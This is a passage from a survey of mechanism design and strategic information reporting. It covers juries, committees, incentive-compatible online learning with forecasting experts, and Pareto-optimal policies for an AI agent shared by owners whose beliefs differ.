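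Experts who share the same preferences can still benefit from having their reports cross-checked. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), two such experts choose what to investigate and then report what they found. Because the decision-maker can compare their reports, there is an equilibrium in which they report truthfully and do as well as if they could commit to honesty. All these checks require experts whose knowledge overlaps. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl study senders who each hold a different piece of interdependent information. They find that cheap talk conveys nothing to a single receiver but can convey everything when there are several receivers.

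### When lying has a cost

Fabricating a report may take staff time or risk a penalty. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) assumes that these burdens grow with the size of the lie and that telling the truth carries none. The receiver chooses between two actions, such as building a barrier or not. Vaccari looks for arrangements in which every sender tells the truth and nobody wastes effort on persuasion.

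A single sender always wastes some effort. Consulting several senders privately can work because they cannot coordinate their persuasion, but it fails if they can discuss their plans beforehand, even without binding promises. Consulting them publicly also fails if their interests are broadly aligned. Of the simple arrangements Vaccari compares, only hearing opposed senders publicly, one after the other, avoids these problems. The first report sets a burden of proof for the second sender, who must make a more extreme claim to overturn a stronger first report. In equilibrium, this burden is just high enough to keep both honest. The result holds only if lying itself makes a sender worse off. Otherwise, none of the arrangements always reveals what the receiver needs to know.

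### Voting as if your vote decides

In a committee, the people with the information also make the decision. Condorcet's 1785 model of a jury assumed that jurors vote according to their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) and Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that rational jurors often would not, even if they all want the same verdict.

Suppose three jurors initially consider guilt and innocence equally likely. Each privately gets a signal that is right 70% of the time, and conviction requires all three to vote guilty. A juror with an innocent signal puts the probability of guilt at 30%. But her vote changes the verdict only if both of the others vote guilty. If they vote according to their signals, both must then have guilty signals. One of these cancels hers, and the other raises the probability of guilt to 70%.

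Each juror has a *threshold of doubt*, the lowest probability of guilt at which she would convict. If hers is below 70%, she votes guilty even when her signal is innocent, so honest voting is not an equilibrium. With a threshold of 50%, there is an equilibrium in which jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty about 31% of the time. The jury then convicts 14% of innocent defendants and 50% of guilty ones, compared with 2.7% and 34% under honest voting.

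The jurors' votes misstate their evidence, but here the misreporting helps the group. Unanimity is too strict a rule for jurors who consider both kinds of error equally bad, and voting against the signal partly corrects it. If half of all defendants are guilty, this reduces the share of wrong verdicts from 34% to 32%. A simple majority rule reduces it further, to 22%, and makes honest voting an equilibrium, because a juror then decides the verdict only when the other two disagree, in which case their signals cancel out.

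With the same assumptions, increasing the jury to twelve under unanimity raises the chance of convicting an innocent defendant to about 21%. Eleven jurors who vote honestly under majority rule convict 8% of innocent defendants. These figures illustrate Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result that requiring unanimity can make wrongful convictions more likely.

### Talking before the vote

Real juries talk before they vote. If all three jurors have a threshold of 50%, they have no reason to hide their signals. They share them, and all vote to convict if at least two signals indicate guilt and to acquit otherwise. It therefore no longer matters whether the rule requires a majority or unanimity, because the verdicts are the same.

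Jurors may misreport their signals if their thresholds for conviction differ. Suppose one juror requires 80% certainty and the other two require 50%. Two guilty signals and one innocent signal imply a 70% probability of guilt, so the strict juror votes guilty only if all three signals are guilty. A lenient juror with an innocent signal knows that her report matters only if the other two signals are guilty, and in that case she wants a conviction. She therefore claims that her signal is guilty too. Deliberation among jurors with different thresholds has the same limits as other cheap talk.

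In *Decision-making in Committees*, Li and Suen (2009) review a wider range of such problems, including cases where members have to spend effort to gather evidence. They conclude that features of committees that look wasteful, such as excessive caution and delay, can partly offset bad incentives.

### A committee biased against the person it serves

Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, study which rule a court should commit to when jurors agree with each other but are more eager to convict than the court. They show that no procedure, including questioning jurors in sequence, serves the court better than a vote. The best rule convicts when the number of guilty votes lies within an interval, so it may acquit when there are too many guilty votes as well as too few. They note that ancient Jewish law similarly acquitted defendants in capital cases when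 the guilty verdict was unanimous.

In their example, each of nine jurors gets a signal that is right two thirds of the time. The jurors want to convict if at least three signals point to guilt, but the court wants at least five. If the court requires five guilty votes, a juror with an innocent signal decides the verdict only when exactly four others vote guilty. There are then four guilty signals in total, which is enough for her but not for the court, so she votes guilty.

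An upper limit on guilty votes discourages a juror from falsely voting guilty. If the court acquits on nine guilty votes, her false vote may free a defendant against whom all the other jurors have evidence. But eight guilty signals among the others are much rarer than four, so this threat alone is too weak. The court must also make some concession to her near the minimum number of votes needed to convict.

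To put numbers on this, suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, that the court's threshold is 50% and that the jurors' is about 6%. Solving Kattwinkel and Winter's optimisation problem for these values gives the following rule:

- convict on five to eight guilty votes,
- convict with a probability of about 96% on four,
- acquit on three or fewer, or on all nine.

With honest votes, this rule gives the right verdict 79% of the time. Convicting on three or more guilty votes, as the jurors would like, gives 68%. Requiring five would give 86% if the jurors voted honestly, but they wouldn't. Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the court can get its ideal result only if it and the jurors would always want the same verdict on the same evidence. They also prove that if the court's threshold is high enough, any optimal rule that depends on the votes must convict at some vote count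 and acquit at a higher one.

This scheme fails if jurors can deliberate. They can share their signals and agree to cast exactly six guilty votes whenever at least three signals indicate guilt. That gets them every conviction they want, and no juror has a reason to break the agreement, so the court is back to 68%. This is consistent with a 2019 result by Ali and Bohren, cited by Kattwinkel and Winter, that a principal can benefit from banning deliberation if the voting rule does not always make conviction more likely as guilty votes increase.

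### Which equilibrium people play

These models limit how much can be communicated in any equilibrium, but they don't guarantee that any communication succeeds. With a bias of 1/20, no equilibrium lets the engineer convey more than three ranges, and there are also equilibria with two ranges or none. If the city ignores her reports, she has no reason to make them informative, so the city is right to ignore them. Theorists call this *babbling*, and it is always an equilibrium of cheap talk, even with several experts.

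Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the engineer learns t, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most ranges. If the two sides coordinate on that equilibrium, the receiver also does better the more similar their preferences are. Once the engineer knows t, she may prefer an equilibrium with fewer ranges. For example, if t is 45%, she wants the city to spend €50 million. A city that ignores her will spend exactly that, but an honest report of "medium" gets her only €30 million. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) proposes a test for choosing among equilibria that, in pure cheap talk, selects the highest payoff the sender can get. It builds on Lipnowski and Ravid's 2020 model of a sender whose preferences do not depend on the facts.

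Voting can also have equilibria in which votes reveal nothing about the evidence. Under the interval rule for nine jurors, six could always vote guilty and three always innocent. No single juror could then change the verdict, so none would have a reason to look at the evidence, and the court would convict every defendant. Kattwinkel and Winter's optimal rule makes honest voting an equilibrium, but it does not rule out this other equilibrium.

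Laboratory experiments suggest that people's messages convey some information but don't closely follow the most informative equilibrium. Minozzi and Woon (2019) had senders advise a receiver one after another by cheap talk, and varied the number of senders, the size of their biases and whether those biases were aligned. Receivers did no better with two senders than with one, even when the senders had competing interests. They learned about the same amount in every condition, which was more than the theory predicted. Senders seem to have exaggerated in a simple way, and receivers recognised this and adjusted. If an engineer always adds ten points to her estimate, a city that knows this can subtract ten and recover the original. In theory she would then add more, but the subjects apparently did not keep escalating.

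Chung and Harbaugh tested a model of biased recommendations and found that most subjects had a limited aversion to lying. Their results suggest that telling decision-makers about an expert's incentives can improve communication even if the advice remains biased.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, ran experiments with several senders and more than one dimension, where full revelation is usually a robust equilibrium. Full revelation occurred in particular settings, but senders generally exaggerated and receivers usually learned only part of the truth. Asking each expert about the issue in which she has no stake therefore works less reliably in the laboratory than in Battaglini's model.

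## Weights that depend on past accuracy

A city that repeatedly asks its experts the same kind of question can compare their answers with what happened and give more weight to those who were right. Suppose the hydrologist, the meteorologist and the engineer now report every week how likely the river is to flood the following week. An expert who keeps exaggerating will look inaccurate and lose influence, so weighting by accuracy seems to discourage the exaggeration that plain averaging rewards. But it also makes the experts want a good record, and an honest report doesn't always produce the best one.

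### Multiplicative weights and regret

The standard method is the *multiplicative weights* algorithm. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and each week the city does the following:

1. It divides each expert's weight by the sum of all the weights to get her share.
2. It collects the reports and either averages them using the shares or draws one expert at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and adopts her report.
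3. Once it knows the outcome, it gives each expert a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 that measures her error.
4. It multiplies her weight by 1 − ηℓ, where η is the *learning rate*, a number that sets how strongly the city reacts to one result.

In this example, η = 0.5 and the loss is quadratic, (p − r)², where p is the report and r is 1 if the river floods and 0 if it doesn't. The experts report 10%, 20% and 30%. If the river floods, their losses are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. Their weights fall to 0.595, 0.68 and 0.755, so their shares become 29.3%, 33.5% and 37.2%. If it doesn't flood, the shares are 34.0%, 33.4% and 32.6%.

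*Regret* is the city's total loss over T weeks minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per week tends to zero as T grows, even when an adversary picks the beliefs and the outcomes. With K experts and a suitable learning rate, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most on the order of √(T ln K).

This guarantee compares the city's loss with the loss from the best expert's *reports*. If all the experts misreport, the city can match the best of them and still do much worse than if it had used their beliefs. Researchers who study strategic experts therefore measure regret against the loss that the best expert's beliefs would have incurred.

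### Absolute error

FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error, |p − r|, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers note. This rewards experts for rounding their beliefs to 0% or 100%, as did the fee that fell in proportion to the error. An expert who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected loss of 0.42 if she reports 70%, but only 0.30 if she reports 100%.

This misreporting can deprive the city of information it needs. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' example, the expert who believes 49% reports 0%, while a colleague honestly reports 100%. Their beliefs average almost 75%, which favors yes, but their reports average 50%, so a city that has to answer yes or no faces a tie.

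Better algorithms only partly reduce the extra loss caused by strategic experts. If the city must answer yes or no every week and experts are honest, the standard algorithm's long-run loss is at most about twice that of the best expert. When experts report to gain weight, its worst-case loss is at least four times the best expert's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers base the update on another proper scoring rule, the spherical score, which makes honesty optimal and guarantees a factor of at most 2 + √2, about 3.4. If the city may randomise its answer, the factor can be reduced to 2.62, compared with 1 when experts are honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no randomised algorithm of this family achieves no regret under absolute loss, whether or not it makes experts honest.

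Under quadratic loss, an expert in this model maximises her expected new weight by reporting her belief. Her expected new weight is her old weight times (1 − η × her expected loss), so it is highest when her expected loss is lowest, and reporting her belief minimises her expected quadratic loss.

### Why quadratic loss is not enough

In that model, experts care about their raw weights. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that an expert should care about her share of the total weight, since doubling everybody's raw weight would leave everybody's influence unchanged. Dividing each weight by the total to get these shares brings back the incentive to misreport.

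In their counterexample, one expert believes 50% and all the others report 0. With three experts and a learning rate of 0.5, her share after a flood is

[1 − 0.5(1 − p)²] / [2 − 0.5(1 − p)²],

because each of the other two has lost half her weight. If there is no flood, the others keep their full weight and her share is

[1 − 0.5p²] / [3 − 0.5p²].

She considers the two outcomes equally likely, and the average of the two shares is highest at a report of about 53.3%.

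| Report | Share after a flood | Share after no flood | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.55% |
| 53.3% | 47.12% | 30.02% | 38.57% |

After a flood the total weight is smaller, so each unit of raw weight she keeps gives her a larger share of it. Accuracy therefore matters more to her if there is a flood, so she overstates how likely a flood is.

The gain here is tiny, and the misreport is only about three percentage points. As more experts report 0, the distortion grows and her best report approaches 67%. The distortion also depends heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, even a very large number of such experts would move her best report only to about 51%. Another reason Freeman and colleagues want exact honesty is that experts otherwise have to study the algorithm and guess one another's reports before deciding what to say.

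### The Weighted-Score Update

Their solution comes from betting. In a *wagering mechanism*, each participant reports a probability and stakes some money, and the mechanism then redistributes the stakes according to accuracy. Freeman and colleagues treat an expert's share as her money. Let π_i be expert i's share, ℓ_i her loss and ℓ̄ the average loss of all the experts, weighted by their shares. If she staked her whole share, an existing mechanism by Lambert and colleagues would pay her

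π_i(1 − ℓ_i + ℓ̄).

These payments add up to 1 because the weighted losses cancel out, so the city never has to divide by a total that depends on the outcome.

If experts staked everything, one bad week could nearly wipe out a good expert. Each therefore stakes only a fraction η of her share and keeps the rest:

new π_i = ηπ_i(1 − ℓ_i + ℓ̄) + (1 − η)π_i = π_i[1 − η(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)].

This rule, the *Weighted-Score Update*, resembles multiplicative weights, except that the city penalises an expert for her loss relative to the average rather than for the loss itself.

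Her own loss is also part of that average. Separating it out gives

new π_i = π_i − ηπ_i(1 − π_i)ℓ_i + (a term that depends only on the others' losses).

The new share falls linearly with ℓ_i, at the same rate, ηπ_i(1 − π_i), whether or not there is a flood. The expert therefore maximises her expected share by minimising her expected loss, and under a proper loss she does that by reporting her belief. In the three-expert example, an honest report of 50% now gives her an expected share of 36.11%, and a report of 53.3% gives her slightly less.

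The regret bound follows from the fact that no share can exceed 1. The best expert starts with a share of 1/K, and each week the city multiplies it by 1 − ηL, where L is her relative loss that week. The logarithms of these factors can therefore add up to at most ln K. Since ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x² for x up to 1/2, and the weekly values of −L add up to the regret R, it follows that

R ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

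Choosing η = √(ln K / T) makes the two terms of the regret bound equal and gives R ≤ 2√(T ln K). For general losses, this is the best possible rate even with honest experts. But for quadratic loss, the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies weights by e^(−ηℓ), can keep regret to the order of ln K if the experts are honest.

The guarantee is weak over short periods. With three experts and five years of weekly forecasts, it allows an average regret of 0.13 per week, while a city that ignored the experts and always forecast 50% would have a loss of only 0.25 per week.

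### A test on football forecasts

Results on real data are better than the worst case. Freeman and colleagues used data from a FiveThirtyEight game in which readers forecast National Football League results. Each of two seasons had 267 games and more than 15,000 participants, of whom 302 in one season and 375 in the other forecast every game. Freeman and colleagues drew random groups from these forecasters, ran each algorithm on the groups' reports and compared its quadratic loss with that of the best forecaster in the group.

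The Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as multiplicative weights, and Hedge did better than both. But all the algorithms received the same recorded reports, which people had submitted under FiveThirtyEight's own rules. The experiment shows that the Weighted-Score Update loses little accuracy when the reports are fixed. It does not test whether people report more honestly under that update, or how much worse multiplicative weights would perform if people adapted their reports to it.

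### Experts who look further ahead

The Weighted-Score Update makes honesty optimal only for an expert who cares only about next week's share. Suppose one of two experts expects her rival's loss in the following week to exceed hers by d. A share of π will then grow to π + ηdπ(1 − π) on average. This expression is concave in π, so extra share is worth more to her when her share is low. She therefore has a reason to tilt this week's report towards the outcome that would leave her with the smaller share. Freeman and colleagues find only negligible gains from such misreports in their examples.

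Looking ahead matters far more when there is a single prize at the end. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, study contests in which the forecaster with the best total score wins. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead reports something above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she considers 80% likely. Misreporting helps her even though the quadratic score is proper, because she is competing for first place rather than a high score.

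Some contestants do behave this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly better than every misreport. Their remedy is a lottery, which they call ELF. For a single event and n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

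1/n + (1/n)(her score − the average score of the others),

where the score is proper and lies between 0 and 1. Her chance of winning rises in a straight line with her score, which makes honesty optimal for the same reason as in the Weighted-Score Update. The drawback is that the best forecaster seldom wins. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so among 100 forecasters even a perfect one wins at most 2% of the time.

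With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty remains optimal as long as each forecaster thinks that the outcome of one event and other forecasters' reports on it reveal nothing about the other events. Witkowski and colleagues call this condition *belief independence*.

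### Approximate and exact honesty over many rounds

One response to forward-looking experts is to accept small misreports. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that standard online learning algorithms are approximately truthful for such experts. A contest based on these algorithms needs only on the order of (log n)/ε² events to select a forecaster whose accuracy is within ε of the best, as few as with honest forecasters. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, describe the underlying guarantee that an expert always does worse if her report differs from her belief by more than order 1/√T. The guarantee assumes that experts do not treat one another's reports as evidence about the outcome.

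To get exact honesty, Freeman and colleagues reran the event lotteries every round to choose which expert to follow. This method makes honesty optimal for forward-looking experts, but the researchers could not prove that it has no regret. On the football data, it did worse than the Weighted-Score Update, especially with many experts.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, closed this gap by using penalties instead of prizes. For every past week, the city draws one expert at random and gives her a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is her loss that week. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, breaking ties at random. The next week, it discards all the points and repeats the draws for every past week.

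An honest report strictly maximises an expert's chance of selection in every later week, so it is best for her however she weighs the near future against the distant future. Komiyama and colleagues bound the regret using a version that keeps its old draws. In that version, penalties also make the choice of expert more stable than prizes would, because the leader can lose her lead only by getting a penalty point herself, and the city draws her on average once in N weeks, where N is the number of experts.

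For T of at least N, the regret is at most of order √(TN) log T, compared with √(T log N) for honest experts. With 100 experts, √N is 10 and √(ln N) is about 2.1, so requiring exact honesty raises the bound considerably in a large group. The regret is higher because the city uses only one expert's loss from each week. If it drew penalty points for every expert independently, it would learn faster, but Komiyama and colleagues show that honesty would no longer always be optimal. They conjecture that every exactly honest mechanism of this kind has regret of at least order √(TN).

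The result requires a strictly proper loss, beliefs that don't change in response to what the algorithm does, and belief independence, which is the hardest to defend. Suppose the engineer suspects that the hydrologist's model has a fault that will spoil its forecasts all year. If the model is sound, the engineer can't beat it anyway, so she should choose the report that serves her best if it is faulty. The hydrologist has reported 10%, so the hydrologist's loss this week will be large only if the river floods. The engineer therefore gains by reporting a higher probability of flooding than she believes. Forecasters who use the same model every week give their rivals this kind of reason to misreport.

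### Hearing one expert at a time

So far the city has heard every expert every week. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes an agency that can pay only one forecaster to research each event. The others report nothing, so the agency never learns how accurate they would have been. Computer scientists call this *bandit feedback*.

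Freeman and colleagues adapt their update by estimating the missing losses. If the city has a 20% chance of choosing an expert and her loss is 0.3, it counts the loss as 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 in weeks when it chooses her and as zero in other weeks. The estimate is right on average, but it becomes very large for an expert the city rarely chooses. To limit this, the city sometimes picks an expert uniformly at random. Regret is then at most of order T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3), while with honest experts it could be of order √(TK). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100.

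Mortazavi and colleagues prove that, whatever learning rate and amount of random choice the city sets, some sequence of losses gives this algorithm regret of order T^(2/3) once T is large enough. A better analysis therefore could not lower its regret bound below that order. Their proof covered only this algorithm and left open whether another could do better.

Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, reduce regret to order √(KT log K) with a small change. Before estimating, the city multiplies the observed loss by 1 − η/q, where q is the probability that it chose the expert. The city knows this factor before the expert reports, so her future share is still linear in her loss and honesty remains optimal. They also give an algorithm that achieves almost the same rate without dividing losses by probabilities, and another that reaches √(KT). Keeping experts honest therefore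 doesn't make regret grow faster with T if they care only about the next round.

Komiyama and colleagues' best guarantee for forward-looking experts is of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3) log T when the city gets one report per round. If the city can also pay a second, randomly chosen expert for a report each round, they can get this back down to √(TN) log T.

Sadeghi and Fazel instead let the city select several experts each round. The city could treat every possible panel as a single expert and apply the Weighted-Score Update, but choosing five experts from fifty would mean tracking more than two million panels. The two researchers propose faster methods, one of which adds random noise to each expert's past losses and selects the experts with the lowest totals. This method makes experts approximately honest if the noise is Laplace, but not if it is the more familiar Gaussian.

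### Stakes and coalitions

All these guarantees assume that an expert wants influence for its own sake and acts alone. If she also cares about what the city does this week, the Weighted-Score Update does little to deter her from misreporting. With three equally weighted experts and the learning rate suited to five years of weekly forecasts, an engineer who adds ten points to her report moves the city's average by more than three points and lowers her expected share next week by about 0.014 percentage points.

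Two experts can also raise their combined share by agreeing on a report. If two experts with equal shares believe the chance of a flood is 20% and 40%, but both report 30%, their average quadratic loss falls by 0.01 whether or not the river floods. They therefore take weight from any expert outside the agreement.

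## Shared policies for parties with different beliefs

A couple might buy one household robot together, or two countries might commission one AI system. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask how such a shared agent should act if its owners disagree about the world. They ask partly because countries that cannot agree on a shared system may race to build rival ones and have less time to make them safe. When a city weights its experts by past accuracy, a good forecaster gains more say over an estimate, but an accurate co-owner of a shared agent can also gain a larger share of whatever the agent's decisions produce.

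The owners choose a *policy*, which specifies what the agent will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy makes one owner better off without making another worse off. Each owner judges policies by the beliefs it holds before the agent starts.

The economist John Harsanyi studied the case in which the parties have the same beliefs. If their utilities are U_A and U_B, his theorem says that a Pareto-optimal agent maximises the expected value of

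w_A U_A + w_B U_B,

with weights that never change. The parties can bargain over the weights once and leave the rest to the agent.

### Betting on a cake

Critch and Russell use a small example to show that fixed weights do not work when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

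If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. When it sees the cake, it compares 30w_A for giving Alice everything, 20 for halving and 30w_B for giving Bob everything, where the weights add up to 1. The colour doesn't affect this comparison. The robot halves the cake if both weights are above 1/3 and otherwise gives all of it to the person with the higher weight. If one weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to the other person, so it could let the colour decide, but the person with the lower weight still gets at most 20.

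Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because they use different probabilities, and they can't both be right. Whatever probability an outsider assigns to red, she expects a total utility of 30 from the bet and 40 from an even split. She also expects at least one of them to get 15 or less from the bet. So Pareto optimality is a weaker reason to choose a policy here than when everyone has the same beliefs.

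### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch and Russell's theorem says how the weights have to change. Suppose the robot has taken actions a and observed o. Under a Pareto-optimal policy, its next action must maximise

w_A P_A(o | a) E_A[U_A] + w_B P_B(o | a) E_B[U_B]

for some nonnegative starting weights. P_A(o | a) is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to those observations, given the robot's actions, and E_A[U_A] is the utility she would now expect from the action under consideration. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule throughout with positive starting weights is Pareto-optimal.

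The robot therefore uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party, and multiplies the party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor, and the robot would again maximize Harsanyi's fixed sum.

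The proof combines the two parties' decision problems into one. In the combined problem, a hidden coin toss puts the robot in the world as Alice describes it with probability w_A, where it earns her utility, and in the world as Bob describes it with probability w_B = 1 − w_A, where it earns his. A policy's expected payoff is then w_A times the utility Alice expects from it plus w_B times the utility Bob expects. Because the robot may choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal pair maximises a weighted sum of this kind. A Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal for the combined problem with some choice of weights.

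The robot never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the robot is in Alice's world rather than Bob's are w_A P_A(o | a) to w_B P_B(o | a). Maximising expected payoff with these odds gives the formula in the theorem.

### What Alice gains by sounding less sure

Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They call this assumption critical and leave it to future work to find ways to satisfy it or do without it. If the robot has to ask the parties for their beliefs, Alice can gain by misreporting hers. The paper doesn't examine this incentive, but the payoffs in its example are enough to derive it.

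Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob honestly reports 10% for red. The table shows the weighted totals that the robot compares, leaving out the starting weights.

| Alice's report for red | Colour seen | All to Alice | Halves | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | Red | **27** | 20 | 3 |
| 90% (honest) | Green | 3 | 20 | **27** |
| 50% | Red | **15** | 12 | 3 |
| 50% | Green | 15 | **28** | 27 |

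When Alice reports 50%, she still gets the whole cake if it is red, and she now gets half if it is green. Her expectation under her true belief rises from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 0.9 × 20 = 18.

If Alice reports a probability r that the cake is red, the robot gives her all of a red cake when 30r > 20r + 2, i.e. when r > 0.2. It halves a green cake when 20(1 − r) + 18 > 27, i.e. when r < 0.55. Any report between 0.2 and 0.55 gets her the 29, so she doesn't need to know Bob's belief exactly. A report of 50% works as long as his probability of red is above 0 and below 25%.

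If Alice reports her belief honestly, she gets far more weight than she needs to win the cake when it is red. If she reports 50% instead, she loses some of that extra weight but gains weight when the cake is green. Similarly, a party to a bet gets worse terms if it reveals how sure it is. Experts whose reports are averaged have the opposite incentive, so they exaggerate.

If Alice reports 50%, Bob does better to report 50% too, because the robot then always halves the cake and he gets 20 instead of 18. Neither can then gain by changing only their own report, so this is an equilibrium, and each gets 20 instead of the 27 they would have had under honesty. Either of them can always secure an even split by copying the other's report, so no equilibrium leaves either with less than 20. The bet can happen in equilibrium only if each reports exactly two thirds for their own colour and the robot,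 which is then indifferent, chooses the bet.

For the misreport to benefit Alice, Bob must also have already accepted equal weights and agreed to whatever policy follows from the reports. The policy that results from her reporting 50% gives him at most half the cake, so he would insist on an even split if he could inspect the policy before agreeing.

### Investors who fake their beliefs

Investors in a market face a similar temptation. *Diverse Beliefs* (Brown and Rogers, 2008) models risk-averse investors who trade a single asset today and learn its value tomorrow. They disagree about its expected value, and each submits a demand that depends on the price. The equilibrium price is a weighted average of their beliefs, with more weight on those of investors who are less risk-averse or less uncertain.

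Brown and Rogers then let the investors trade as if they held other beliefs. If p is an investor's weight in the price, the best belief to fake is

(1 − p) × true belief + p × price,

where the price is the one that results when everyone fakes in this way. Each investor moves towards the market's view because a large demand would push the price against her. Brown and Rogers prove that this never leaves all the investors better off than honesty, and numerical examples show that it can leave all of them worse off.

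When two investors differ only in their beliefs, both lose by misreporting them. Suppose one thinks the asset is worth €110 and the other €90. If they are honest, they trade at €100. If they misreport, they act as though they believed €105 and €95, which leaves the price unchanged but halves the amount they trade. By Brown and Rogers' formulas, each then keeps three quarters of the gain she would expect from honest trading. With n investors who are identical in terms of risk, each keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n², which is 99% for ten investors. The loss is therefore largest when there are only two parties, as with Alice and Bob.

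### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the same rule for shifting weights and also assumed common knowledge. The framework kept that name, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested it in a simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. Their agent moves across a grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2.

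In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight moves, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

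Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's expected reward at each step. In the first world, the second party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The theorem covers the parties' preferences before the agent starts, so it does not imply that a party would still want to cooperate after losing the bet.

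None of this work ensures honest reports, because it assumes the agent already knows the parties' true beliefs. Alice's report of 50% gets her more cake than an honest 90% would, although by her own belief it predicts the colour less well. This is a counterexample to the view of one NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that rewarding good predictions "eliminates the problem of cheating". Another reviewer objected that parties may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough, and that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one. The first objection is more serious for the theorem, whose weights can't be computed without the beliefs.

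### Bargaining with private beliefs

Economists have found a way to get honest reports in a narrower problem where the parties can pay each other. *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2007) studies two risk-neutral parties who privately hold different beliefs and want to bet. They bet on what one of them will later do, because no court could verify the state of the world. For example, a fashion retailer and its supplier can bet on the size of the retailer's next order.

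The retailer can manipulate this bet by ordering the wrong amount, so the stakes can't exceed what a wrong order would cost it. Eliaz and Spiegler ask when a mechanism can arrange the largest bet that the retailer won't manipulate, with both parties joining voluntarily and reporting honestly in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The answer depends on two costs, that of ordering too little when demand is strong and that of ordering too much when it is weak:

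- If the costs are equal, such a mechanism exists whatever distribution the beliefs come from.
- If one of them is zero, no such mechanism exists for any distribution.
- In between, it exists for more distributions the closer the costs are to each other.

An auction works when both mistakes cost the same. Suppose either would cost the retailer €10,000. Both parties submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins the right to receive €10,000 from the other if the order is large. They split the winning bid equally. If each belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid is €13,333 times the probability the bidder assigns to strong demand. A retailer who puts that probability at 30% therefore bids €4,000, and a supplier who puts it at 60% bids €8,000. The supplier wins and in effect pays the retailer €4,000. The supplier expects to gain €2,000 from the bet, and the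 retailer expects to gain €1,000.

The parties submit bids, but a mechanism could instead ask for their beliefs and place the bids for them, as the revelation principle suggests. The parties have reason to report honestly because neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling the right to the prize. A buyer would like to understate its belief and a seller to overstate it, and with equal costs these temptations offset each other enough to keep the reports honest. With very unequal costs, the retailer is usually the seller, and the problem resembles the sale of the piano, where no mechanism captures every worthwhile trade. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) studies the same question for two agents who bet on the outcome of a game they are about to play.

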